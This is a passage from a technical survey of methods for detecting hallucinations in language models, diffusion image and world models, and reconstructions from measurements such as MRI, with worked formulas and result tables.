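The most direct way to detect hallucinations is to split an answer into separate claims, search for documents about each one, and have a person or a second model check whether the documents support the claim. This method needs only the text of the answer and a good collection of sources, so it works on any model, including one whose inner workings are hidden. The amount of work grows with the number of claims.

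Showing that a work does not exist takes some care. Some of Naboulsi's test questions were supposed to have no correct citation, so Naboulsi had to rule out real works that would fit. A program searched three indexes of scholarly literature and one of court cases for titles within three characters of each candidate's. It then compared the candidate's meaning with the five closest search results and rejected the candidate if any was too similar. In a trial, the similarity check caught all 30 known near-duplicates, but it also treated three of six pairs of different papers on related subjects as the same work. Such false matches are harmless when choosing test questions, but in a detector they would let an invented reference pass because it resembles a real one. A stricter match would flag a real reference that contains a typing error.

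Search can also miss real works. Naboulsi used a language model to look up citations on the web, and its searches got worse during the study. It failed to confirm some real works, so the fabrication rates from that period are upper limits. Failing to find a work is generally weaker evidence of fabrication than finding a record that contradicts the citation, especially if the work is obscure.

Letting a model search before it answers is another safeguard, but its answers still need checking. Naboulsi cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that query a case-law database first. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* points out that even with perfect retrieval, a model can misread what it retrieves or fail to resolve a conflict between two sources.

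### Asking several times

When a model has to guess a birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, so repeated answers tend to differ, as DeepSeek-V3's did. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word "confabulation" only for such arbitrary answers. A detector can use the disagreement between answers to identify them without any outside source.

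SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, samples several further answers to the same question and measures how well they agree with the original. It needs only the ability to ask again. Simple comparison of words has a drawback, because two answers can agree in substance and share few words. Kuhn and colleagues therefore proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, placing two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other, and then computes

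SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of cluster i given the question. One can estimate it by the share of samples in the cluster. Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. Then SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30.

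Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers are identical, even if they are wrong. A model that has learned a common mistake, such as crediting the light bulb to Edison alone, can therefore repeat it every time without being flagged. Semantic entropy also gives one score for the question rather than a score for each answer. If a model dates the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1932 in seven answers out of ten and to 1923 in the other three, the entropy is 0.61. It would still be 0.61 if the two years were swapped, so the score shows that the answer is uncertain but not which year is correct.

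The SimpleQA trial in *Nature* tested a very small version of this method. Each model answered each question twice, then kept its first answer if it judged the two consistent and abstained otherwise. Kalai and colleagues report scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Share of wrong answers removed | Share of correct answers lost |
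|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% | 8% |

The last two columns are in effect a detection rate and a false alarm rate. For three models, a single repetition caught about two thirds of the errors. It caught only a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which was already declining to answer about a third of the questions. Perhaps a model that abstains on its least certain answers is left mostly with consistent errors, which repetition can't detect.

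Drawing and comparing more answers takes more computation. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) tested SINdex, a relative of semantic entropy that draws ten extra answers per question, on four open models and four data sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions (real search queries) and BioASQ (biomedicine). Its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 across the sixteen combinations of model and data set.

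### Reading the token probabilities

A model already computes probabilities for its tokens, so a detector that uses them adds almost no computation. The detector needs access to these probabilities, which only some providers of closed models allow. The simplest measure is perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability of the chosen tokens falls. On three of the four models that Yao and colleagues tested, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.62. On the fourth, gemma-2-2b, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.76.

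Averaging token probabilities over a sentence hides uncertainty about individual tokens. In "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923", only the year is wrong, and the high probabilities of the other words offset any low probability given to the year. Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may give each of three synonyms a probability of one third and still have the fact right.

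*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) addresses the dilution problem by treating the probabilities as a time series. For each token, it takes 20 log-probabilities, those of the chosen token and its leading alternatives, and adds five summary measures, such as the entropy among the alternatives. A small recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions. It then averages only the 15% of positions with the strongest internal signal, so that a short burst of uncertainty can determine the result.

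Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled answers from chat, summarization, question answering and descriptions of data. They tested it on these tasks and on six others, including mathematics, computer code and world knowledge. It reached an AUROC of 0.72 using probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B. A baseline that used only the length of the answer, since long answers offer more chances for error, reached 0.56. The order of the tokens matters, because the best detector that used only summary statistics had an F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 0.43, compared with 0.67 for HALT.

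The six new tasks were not fully unseen, because Shapiro and colleagues used validation data from all ten tasks to choose settings and the alarm threshold. They also ran existing answers through Llama and recorded the probabilities it assigned to them. For text by another system, the result therefore measures how unlikely Llama would have been to write it, rather than the uncertainty of the model that did. That may still be useful for checking text of unknown origin.

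No method of processing a model's probabilities will help when the model is confidently wrong. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on training models that answer from retrieved documents, found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. Confidence and accuracy rose together, but on average they differed by about 32 percentage points.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A network's activations are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They can hold information that the answer leaves out. Anthropic, for example, found a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 gave a confident answer despite internal uncertainty. To use the activations, researchers record them for answers known to be true or false, then train a small classifier to tell the true answers from the false ones. At run time this takes a single pass and, in the method of Yao and colleagues,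 less than 2% of the computation needed to generate the answer. But it requires labeled answers and the model's weights, so an outside user can't apply it to a closed model.

The usual weakness is that such classifiers learn features of the subject along with features of error. Yao and colleagues tried to separate the two geometrically. They take the activations at the last token of the question, h_Q, and at the last token of the answer, h_A, and remove from h_A the part that points in the direction of h_Q:

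v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

In two dimensions, for example, if h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 1), removing the part of h_A that lies along h_Q, which is (3, 0), leaves v = (0, 1). Yao and colleagues expected the removed part to reflect mainly the question's subject, so a classifier that uses only v should work better on a new subject.

When training and test questions came from the same data set, keeping the question helped. A version that used both h_Q and v had the highest AUROC on all sixteen combinations of model and data set. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B, it scored 0.90. SAPLMA, an earlier classifier that uses only the answer's activations, scored 0.85, while SINdex scored 0.66 and perplexity scored 0.53.

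The ranking changed when Yao and colleagues trained the classifiers on the three general data sets and tested them on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The table shows AUROCs on BioASQ for classifiers trained on biomedical questions and for classifiers trained only on the general data sets. SINdex needs no training on labeled answers, so it has one figure per model.

| Model | SINdex (ten samples) | SAPLMA, same subject → new subject | Classifier on v alone, same subject → new subject |
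|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.55 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.64 | 0.80 → 0.78 |

SAPLMA fell almost to chance on Qwen3-14B, and removing the question's direction prevented most of the loss. SINdex still beat every transferred classifier on all four models, though only narrowly on gemma-2-2b. Yao and colleagues compare their transfer results only with other classifiers. For a subject without labeled answers, sampling ten answers seems safer than transferring a classifier, if it is practical. The figures come from one random seed and fairly small models, so a difference of a point or two means little.

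### A second model as judge

One can also give the question and answer to another language model and ask whether the answer is true. This requires no access to the first model and takes one more model call, perhaps to a larger and more expensive model. It can work very well when the second model is also given the evidence. In the peer-review test by Lin and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 was given the paper under review and caught most of the bad reviews with very few false alarms.

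Without evidence, a model judge has to rely on its own training, and it may have learned the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Style can also distort its judgments. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that model judges give higher scores to long answers even when they contain errors, and often accept fluent falsehoods. As an extreme case, Naboulsi built a model that ranked answers only by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It ranked the output of models with later training higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more, although they also fabricated far more.

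These weaknesses also affect research on the other detectors. Researchers often use a model judge to decide which answers in a test set are hallucinations, so the AUROC partly measures agreement with that judge. Kalai and colleagues note the same problem in four of the ten benchmarks they reviewed, which use language models for grading and may occasionally give credit for a confident wrong answer.

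### Combining several scores

Different detectors miss different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. But if any single detector can flag an answer, their false alarms add up. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) use a statistical procedure that limits the overall rate of false alarms.

They start with a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly. For a new question, they compute each detector's score and ask how unusual it would be among the correct cases. If n is the size of the calibration set and m of its questions score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + n). With 999 calibration questions, 4 of which score as high, it is 5/1,000, or 0.005. They then sort the p-values from the K detectors and compare the j-th smallest with

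α/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) × j/K

where α is the false alarm rate that the user will accept. (The published rule divides by a further factor slightly above 1, to allow for the finite calibration set.) With four detectors and α = 10%, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. One p-value below 0.012 is enough for a flag. So are two below 0.024, which means that two moderate warnings can count where neither would alone. If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate will very probably stay below α.

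Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the method on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, with four families of models. The best single score varied with the dataset and model, while the combined method performed well throughout, though it was not always the best. It is a reasonable choice for a user who doesn't know in advance which score will suit a model.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed hallucinations, and it assumes that new questions resemble those in the calibration set. All the scores in these experiments measure disagreement or uncertainty among the same 20 sampled answers, so they can all miss an error that the model repeats 20 times. Checking answers against outside sources would help more than adding another measure of disagreement.

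The labels are also crude. An answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of the words that two texts share in the same order, reaches 0.3 against the reference answer. "The bridge opened in 1923" shares four out of five words with "The bridge opened in 1932" and scores 0.8. The problem is smaller for answers of a word or two, but when answers are full sentences, the calibration set could include some of the errors that the method should detect.

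### What a look-up costs

Text is easier to check than most other generated material because someone has often already established the fact in question and written it down. According to Voss, by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations faced a sanctions order of more than $110,000. They could have searched a case-law database for the 15 names in minutes. Checking whether a real case supports an argument takes longer because someone has to read the decision.

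Look-up cannot check a birthday that was never published, and the right answer to a question about one is "I don't know". But many of the facts that models learn worst are easy to find. When a date of birth appears in only one obituary, a model has very little to learn from, and Kalai and colleagues' bound predicts frequent errors on facts of this kind. A search can still check the date by finding that obituary.

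## How are hallucinations detected in diffusion models?

A generated image of a hand or a generated airflow cannot be checked by looking it up in a database. Most detectors for diffusion models therefore use signals from the generation process itself, much as semantic entropy uses disagreement between repeated answers. Their design is based on a theory of what causes the errors.

### Why samples land between the peaks

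Aithal and colleagues first trained a diffusion model with 1,000 denoising steps on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, centered on 1, 2 and 3. They then generated 100 million samples. Some fell in the gaps between the peaks, where there were no training points.

The cause lies in the last denoising steps. The score points from a noisy reading toward the best estimate of the clean value. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the exact best estimate for a reading of 1.45 is 1.10, because the reading most likely came from the peak at 1. For a reading of 1.55, it is 1.90. A shift of 0.1 in the reading therefore moves the estimate by 0.8 and changes the score from about −35 to +35. This change becomes more abrupt as the noise fades. A sampler that follows the exact score is pushed strongly away from the midpoint and ends on a peak.

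A neural network has trouble learning such a sudden jump. When Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned score beside the true one, the learned score sloped gently between the peaks, or modes, of the distribution, most visibly in the last 20 steps. A sample near the midpoint then gets only a weak push, and the denoising can end before the sample reaches a mode. This explains how mode interpolation happens and why it disappeared when they used the exact score.

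Interpolation happens only between nearby peaks. On a square grid of 25 peaks, the stray samples lay between horizontal or vertical neighbors but not between diagonal ones.

The explanation is less direct for images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on small pictures with three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each present half the time. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice, though no training picture did. The repeated shapes were sharp, whereas averaging two training pictures pixel by pixel would give faint, overlapping ones. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation, where pictures with two squares lay between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom. They saw this in a two-dimensional projection, which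 can distort distances, so the evidence is weaker than for the numbers on a line.

Later work supports the general idea that overly smooth scores cause hallucinations. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) deliberately smoothed the learned score, either by penalizing large network weights or by using less training data. Both changes put more samples in the gaps, but they also make the network worse in general, so they don't isolate smoothness as the cause. The reverse test is more persuasive, since a training penalty on overly smooth scores reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%.

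Bhosale and colleagues also prove a lower bound. At a distance d outside a dense region of data, the model's density is at least

C × exp(−Sd − Ld²/2)

where C is the lowest density on the region's edge, S limits the size of the score and L limits how fast the score can change. The score is the slope of the log-density, so if it is limited in size and can't change quickly, the density can't fall quickly either. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the guaranteed density outside the data. On the images of hands, the link was moderate. The error in the learned score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations.

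### Variance along the denoising path

The same steep region suggests a detector. At each step t the network has an estimate of the finished item, x̂₀(t). Halfway between two peaks, a small movement of the sample swings this estimate widely. Near a peak it hardly matters: in the example above, a shift of 0.1 changes the exact estimate by only 0.02, compared with 0.8 at the midpoint. The learned slope is gentler than the exact one, but it is still far steeper in the gap than on a peak. Aithal and colleagues therefore take the n estimates from a chosen window of steps and compute their variance:

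Hal = (1/n) Σ (x̂₀(t) − mean of x̂₀)²

If five successive estimates are 1.02, 1.01, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01, the variance is 0.00004. If they are 1.3, 1.7, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5, it is 0.02, 500 times as large. The check adds little computation because the sampler has already produced the estimates. One can also apply it to a finished sample by adding noise back and using the network to compute new estimates.

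On the synthetic data, a threshold on this variance removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept 98% of the good samples for the three peaks. The corresponding figures were 96% and 95% for the grid, and 95% and 95% for the shapes. If 50 of 1,000 pictures of shapes were faulty, this filter would discard about 95 pictures, half of them sound, and 0.3% of the remaining pictures would be faulty. Losing the sound pictures is acceptable when replacements are easy to generate.

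Aithal and colleagues tested the filter on labeled images of generated hands, 88 with five fingers and 40 with too many or too few. It removed 80% of the hallucinations and kept 81% of the good images, which would cut the share of bad hands in that set from 31% to about 10%. The 80% is a rough figure because it is based on only 40 bad hands.

The filter was also used in training models on their own output. On the grid, the peaks had almost merged into one by the 20th generation of such training. Removing the high-variance samples before each round slowed the buildup of errors more than removing samples at random did.

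### Testing the neighborhood of a sample

The variance detector follows one sample through time. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RODS*, look sideways instead and ask how the network would behave if the sample were slightly different. At each step, their method finds the small shift δ, of fixed length, that most increases the size of the score-based direction v that the sampler is about to follow. It then computes

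H(x) = ‖ ∇‖v(x + δ)‖ − ∇‖v(x)‖ ‖

H measures how abruptly the strength of the push changes around the sample. If H is above a threshold, the sampler computes its next step at a shifted point and applies it to the original sample. The network needs no retraining.

Tian and colleagues report that their method detected more than 70% of hallucinations and corrected more than 25%. In 1,080 generated animal faces, it flagged 7 of the 8 that people had labeled as faulty. In 1,080 human faces, it flagged 29 of the 40 faulty ones and repaired 9, or 31% of the faulty faces it flagged and 23% of all 40. The false alarm rate for human faces was just under 20%, so the method probably also flagged around 200 faces that had no faults. Tian and colleagues found that the correction did not make such images worse, in which case a false alarm wastes only some computing time. It would waste far more if an engineer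 had to run a simulation for every flag.

For hands, Tian and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.005, from 0.09 for human faces, and flagged 165 of 169 bad images. They use this setting to attempt a correction on anything suspicious, and for data with many hallucinations they apply the correction to every image. The correction lowered the share of bad hands from 19.4% to 14.3% and raised the time per run from 2.7 to 4.8 seconds. Running the ordinary sampler with 200 steps instead of 40 took 13.8 seconds and gave 16.9% bad hands.

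*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) uses the second derivative of the score. Near a peak, the score is almost a straight line, so its second derivative is close to zero. Around the midpoint between two peaks, the score bends sharply. Just left of the midpoint, the score is negative and its second derivative is positive, so subtracting a small multiple of the second derivative strengthens the push toward the left peak. Just right of the midpoint, both signs are reversed, so the same subtraction strengthens the push toward the right peak. In effect, this restores some of the steepness that the network smoothed away.

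For an image, which has thousands of dimensions, the counterpart of the second derivative is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along every dimension. To estimate it with little computation, Chandran and colleagues nudge every pixel up or down at random, evaluate the network at that nudge and at its opposite, and average over three such pairs. In one dimension, the correction cut in-between samples from 250 to 28 per 100,000. For pictures of shapes, the share with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good pictures stayed at 92%, so the correction moved samples out of the gaps without making more of them valid.

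The Laplacian is an imperfect warning sign. It peaked partway through sampling for most of the faulty pictures, but also for some correct ones in which an extra shape had appeared and then vanished. A detector based on this peak would therefore flag some pictures whose errors disappear before sampling ends.

### Counting the directions of change

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) consider how many independent ways an output can vary and remain valid. A hand can turn, spread its fingers or have darker skin, but it can't have 5.4 fingers. They suspect that a hallucination occurs where the model allows an extra way to vary, such as in the number of fingers.

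They estimate this number, the local intrinsic dimension, by adding a little noise to a finished image and having the network predict the noise. If valid data lie along a line in a plane, the network can predict the part of the noise that points away from the line, because no valid point lies there. It can't predict the part along the line, because the shifted point looks like another valid one. If the noise has variance 1 in each direction, the expected squared error is 1, the dimension of the line. For a flat surface in space, it would be 2. A high error on a finished image means that the model treats many directions of change as valid.

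Sobieski and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension with the trajectory variance of Aithal and colleagues and with a third measure, how much the results vary when the image is regenerated 32 times with slightly different starting noise. All three worked well on 128 generated hands, with intrinsic dimension the best, but none worked well on other images. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Generated images | Trajectory variance | Spread after changing the noise | Intrinsic dimension |
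|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The result for shapes is hard to reconcile with the original one. A filter that removes 95% of hallucinations and keeps 95% of good samples must have an AUROC of at least 0.90, but Sobieski and colleagues got 0.58 on similar images. They used a different network, fewer sampling steps and a somewhat different rule for what counts as faulty, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. A good result on one model is therefore little reason to trust the detector on another.

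Another problem is that the best window of denoising steps for the variance detector depends on the kind of image. It was near the end of denoising for hands but close to the beginning, when the image is still mostly noise, for animal faces. Sobieski and colleagues chose each window to give the best result, which requires labeled examples, and the detector still did little better than chance on animal faces.

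They also used intrinsic dimension to correct samples, by steering them toward lower values. This reduced the share of bad hands from 29% to 9%, and of bad human faces from 8.2% to 4.2%. RODS did much less well in the same trial, although two of its developers were on the team. Its better variant reduced the share of bad hands only to 26%, a change within the margin of error, and made the digits worse.

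With Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, the new correction reduced the rate of bad hands from 77% to 53% on a prompt chosen to provoke them, but no single setting worked for every image. Sobieski and colleagues suggest this is because a normal hand in front of an elaborate background may have the same intrinsic dimension as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain wall. The signal responds to complexity, which has many harmless sources in varied data.

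### How sampling settings change the error rate

These studies relied on people to find the bad images, which for hands takes about 12 minutes per 100, according to Bhosale and colleagues. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated the detection of counting errors. It used three training sets with strict rules: 30,000 pictures with at most one each of three shapes, 30,000 rendered tabletops with at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands. Separate networks then counted the objects in the generated images. For hands, one network first rejected images too deformed to count (96% accurate against human judgments), and another counted the fingers (99% accurate).

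This made it practical to test how the sampler affects the error rate. When Fu and colleagues went from 25 to 100 steps with a fast deterministic sampler, errors on the simple data fell from 3.5% to 2.3% for shapes and from 10.0% to 8.9% for tabletops, but errors on hands rose.

| Sampler | Hands too deformed to count | Wrong number of fingers | Wrong number, as a share of countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|
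| Deterministic, 25 steps | 18.06% | 12.95% | 15.8% |
| Deterministic, 50 steps | 12.51% | 13.85% | 15.8% |
| Deterministic, 100 steps | 10.63% | 14.55% | 16.3% |
| Fresh noise at each step, 1,000 steps | 2.39% | 10.75% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that extra steps make the counting errors worse. However, the last column, which leaves out the deformed hands, suggests that most of the increase comes from hands that would have been too deformed to count and are now clear enough to count as errors. The extra steps made the images look better but hardly helped the model draw the right number of fingers. Only the slow sampler that adds fresh noise at each step clearly reduced both deformed hands and counting errors.

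Standard measures of image quality don't reliably reveal counting errors. The most common one, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. FID correlated closely with the share of deformed hands, but its correlation with counting errors was positive for tabletops and negative for hands. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate each hand together with its outline, wrong finger counts at 100 steps fell from 14.6% to 10.5%, but the FID worsened from 25 to 35.

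### Predicting errors in world models

A world model generates the next frames of a scene from past frames and an action, so that a robot or a game-playing program can try out a plan before acting. An error in an early frame carries over into every later one. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, built a data set to study such errors. It has 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, mazes and arcade games, and each task has a live simulator that can supply the true outcome. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other 10 to test it on unfamiliar ones.

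Their model works in stages. An encoder compresses each frame into a code, a flow-matching network predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination accordingly:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the scene before any prediction. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
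- In action-marginalized hallucination, the model ignores the action and shows a plausible future that the user can't control.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens as the frames accumulate, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang propose a predictor for each stage, and none needs labels. The first decodes the predicted code into an image, encodes that image again and measures the difference between the two codes, on the theory that a corrupted scene won't be reproduced accurately. The second measures how much the estimate of the clean code changes between successive denoising steps, which is close to the variance detector of Aithal and colleagues. The third repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures the disagreement. All three rise when there is a lot of motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them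 by the average motion.

On 9,000 test sequences, each predictor had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the accuracy of the generated video. Hansen and Wang also computed AUROCs for two kinds of failure. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them raised the prediction error by no more than 10%, and a scene as diverging if the video was no more accurate than repeating the last frame.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
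|---|---|---|
| Round-trip difference | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Movement between denoising steps | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between random starts | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Motion alone predicts diverging scenes equally well, so the figures for them are less impressive than they look. A repeated frame is hard to beat when nothing moves, so the label depends partly on motion, and dividing by motion makes the predictors depend on it too. The label also measures accuracy rather than plausibility, so a blurry video counts as a hallucination. The results for ignored actions are better evidence because the predictors clearly outperform motion alone.

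Hansen and Wang's main claim is that hallucination is a problem of data coverage. On four tasks, they mapped where the player or object had been in the training data, and the round-trip difference was highest in rarely visited places, especially around the edges. The training data were also very uneven across tasks, with 20 tasks supplying 26% of the frames and another 20 supplying 0.7%. Sampling all tasks equally in further training improved all three predictors and the accuracy of the video. For each of the 10 unfamiliar tasks, they used the round-trip difference to choose which actions to try and collected 50 new runs where it was high. After the model was trained on these runs, a planner using it scored 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 before and 0.36 after training on runs by expert programs or people.

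More varied data clearly helps, but thin coverage does not seem to be the whole explanation for failures, because direct measures of coverage predict them less well than the instability signals in the table do. The number of frames for a task predicts diverging scenes barely better than chance. Some tasks are probably harder to learn than others from the same amount of video. Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks and one fairly small model.

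### Errors that are stable

All of these internal signals measure how much the model's estimates vary or how far an output lies from the training data, but not whether the output is correct. Trajectory variance, for example, cannot detect an error shared by every estimate along the path. If every estimate is wrong by the same amount b, the mean is also wrong by b, so the differences from the mean and the variance do not change. The estimates 1.02, 1.01, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.01 have a variance of 0.00004 whether the true value is 1 or 7. Disagreement between random starts misses a shared error for the same reason.

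A model of airflow in a room may learn to place an eddy slightly too far from the wall, perhaps because its training simulations did. It will then make the same error every time, so methods that look for fluctuating estimates or disagreement will miss it. A map that shows the flow for the wrong inlet speed can also go undetected. It may lie among the training maps, with no gap nearby, so its score and intrinsic dimension may both look normal.

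Hansen and Wang's results include a case in which a better signal went with a less useful model. When they trained on runs of the unfamiliar tasks in which no action was ever taken, the round-trip difference fell from 3.8 to 1.5, which suggests far fewer hallucinations. The planner's score also fell, from 0.28 to 0.16. The model now reproduced the new scenes well but had seen nothing of what actions do in them. (The scores come from three attempts per task, so they are rough.)

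The signals can also wrongly flag a correct output because it is new. Rathkopf makes this objection to defining hallucination by the support of the data, and Chandran and colleagues accept that it applies to their own method, which they consider poorly suited to designing new proteins.

Fu and colleagues' finger counter avoids both problems for the one property it checks. It applies a rule from outside the generator, so it can catch a six-fingered hand even if the model arrived at it steadily. But the rule has to be known in advance, and even for counting fingers, Fu and colleagues had to mark the fingertips in 2,000 generated images to train the counter.

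## How are false details detected in images reconstructed from measurements?

An MRI scan shows a particular patient, so a realistic picture of a healthy brain is wrong if that patient has a tumor. The internal signals of a diffusion model may not reveal the error, because the picture looks normal. But the picture also has to agree with the data the scanner recorded.

Recovering an unknown image from measurements is an inverse problem, and in most kinds of imaging it has the form

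y = f(x) + e

Here x is the unknown image, y the measurements and e the noise. The forward model f computes the measurements that a given image would produce. In MRI, f is a Fourier transform, which splits the image into spatial frequencies, and a fast scan records only some of them. In computed tomography (CT), f gives the number of X-ray photons that pass through the object along each ray. For a telescope, f blurs the image of the sky, and for a satellite, it averages the image of the ground within each coarse pixel. Reconstructing 2.5-meter pixels from a satellite's 10-meter pixels means estimating 16 unknowns for every measured value. A neural network fills in what the measurements don't determine, using what it has learned about similar images.

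These forward models take little computation, so one can run a finished reconstruction through f and compare the result with y. (In the inverse design of machines, f is usually the slow simulation itself.) *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) calls a reconstruction consistent if the result matches y to within the noise. An inconsistent reconstruction is wrong somewhere, and one can detect this without ground truth.

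### Why agreement with the data is not enough

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the instrument measures their sum, which is 4. The images (2, 2) and (4, 0) both fit this measurement exactly. Their difference, (2, −2), sums to zero, so adding it to an image doesn't change the measurement. The null space of the measurement function f is the set of all such differences. A network that returns (4, 0) when the truth is (2, 2) has invented a contrast between the pixels, and one that returns (2, 2) when the truth is (4, 0) has erased a real contrast. Both results pass the consistency test.

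The feasible set contains every realistic image that could have produced the measurement, and its diameter is the distance between its two most distant members. Suppose the measurement gives only the sum of two pixels' brightnesses, which is 4. If any pair of non-negative brightnesses is realistic, the feasible set runs from (4, 0) to (0, 4) and has a diameter of √32, or 5.7. If only (2, 2) and (4, 0) are realistic, the diameter is √8, or 2.8. If the two pixels are always equal, only (2, 2) remains and the diameter is zero. Knowledge of what images normally look like can resolve the ambiguity, as long as it holds for the object in the scanner. Noise enlarges the feasible set, because images with slightly different sums also fit the measurement.

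No method that gives a single answer can guarantee an error below half the diameter. With (2, 2) and (4, 0) as the candidates, the safest answer is the midpoint (3, 1), which is 1.4 away from both. But (3, 1) is not a realistic image in this example, just as the midpoint of two sharp photographs is typically blurry. A method that always returns a realistic image must return one of the two candidates, and its error is 2.8 if it returns the wrong one. Blau and Michaeli described the general conflict between realism and accuracy in 2018 as the perception–distortion tradeoff.

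### When a false detail gets in

Iagaru and colleagues define hallucination as the transfer of a false detail. A method hallucinates a detail d on a true image x if x + d is realistic and the method, given measurements of x, returns an image close to x + d and far from x. Precisely, for every noise vector in a chosen set, the output must be within η of x + d and at least η away from x, and for at least one of those vectors it must equal x + d. In the two-pixel case, a network that returns (4, 0) for a true (2, 2) has transferred the detail (2, −2). The definition covers erased features, since d can be the removal of a cyst. It also covers a realistic fracture line added to an unbroken bone, which the support definition misses.

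Iagaru and colleagues compute distances only within a region of interest, because even a large error in a small lesion barely changes the average over a whole MRI slice. A lesion of 20 × 20 pixels, for example, takes up 0.4% of a 320 × 320 slice.

They prove that a consistent method can transfer only details that are almost invisible to the instrument. If the noise is smaller than ε, the measurements of x + d and x differ by at most 2ε, because the recorded data lie within ε of what the true image would give and a consistent reconstruction must also match the data to within ε. If the noise in the two-pixel instrument is always below 0.1, a false detail can change the sum by at most 0.2.

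Another theorem shows that if two realistic images have nearly the same measurements, a network that recovers one very accurately under all the relevant noise must get the other wrong. For example, a network that returns (4, 0) whenever that is the truth will also return (4, 0) when the truth is (2, 2), because its input is 4 in both cases. To show that a network would hallucinate, it is therefore enough to find an image it recovers well and another realistic image that the instrument can't distinguish from it. This doesn't require knowing the truth behind any new scan.

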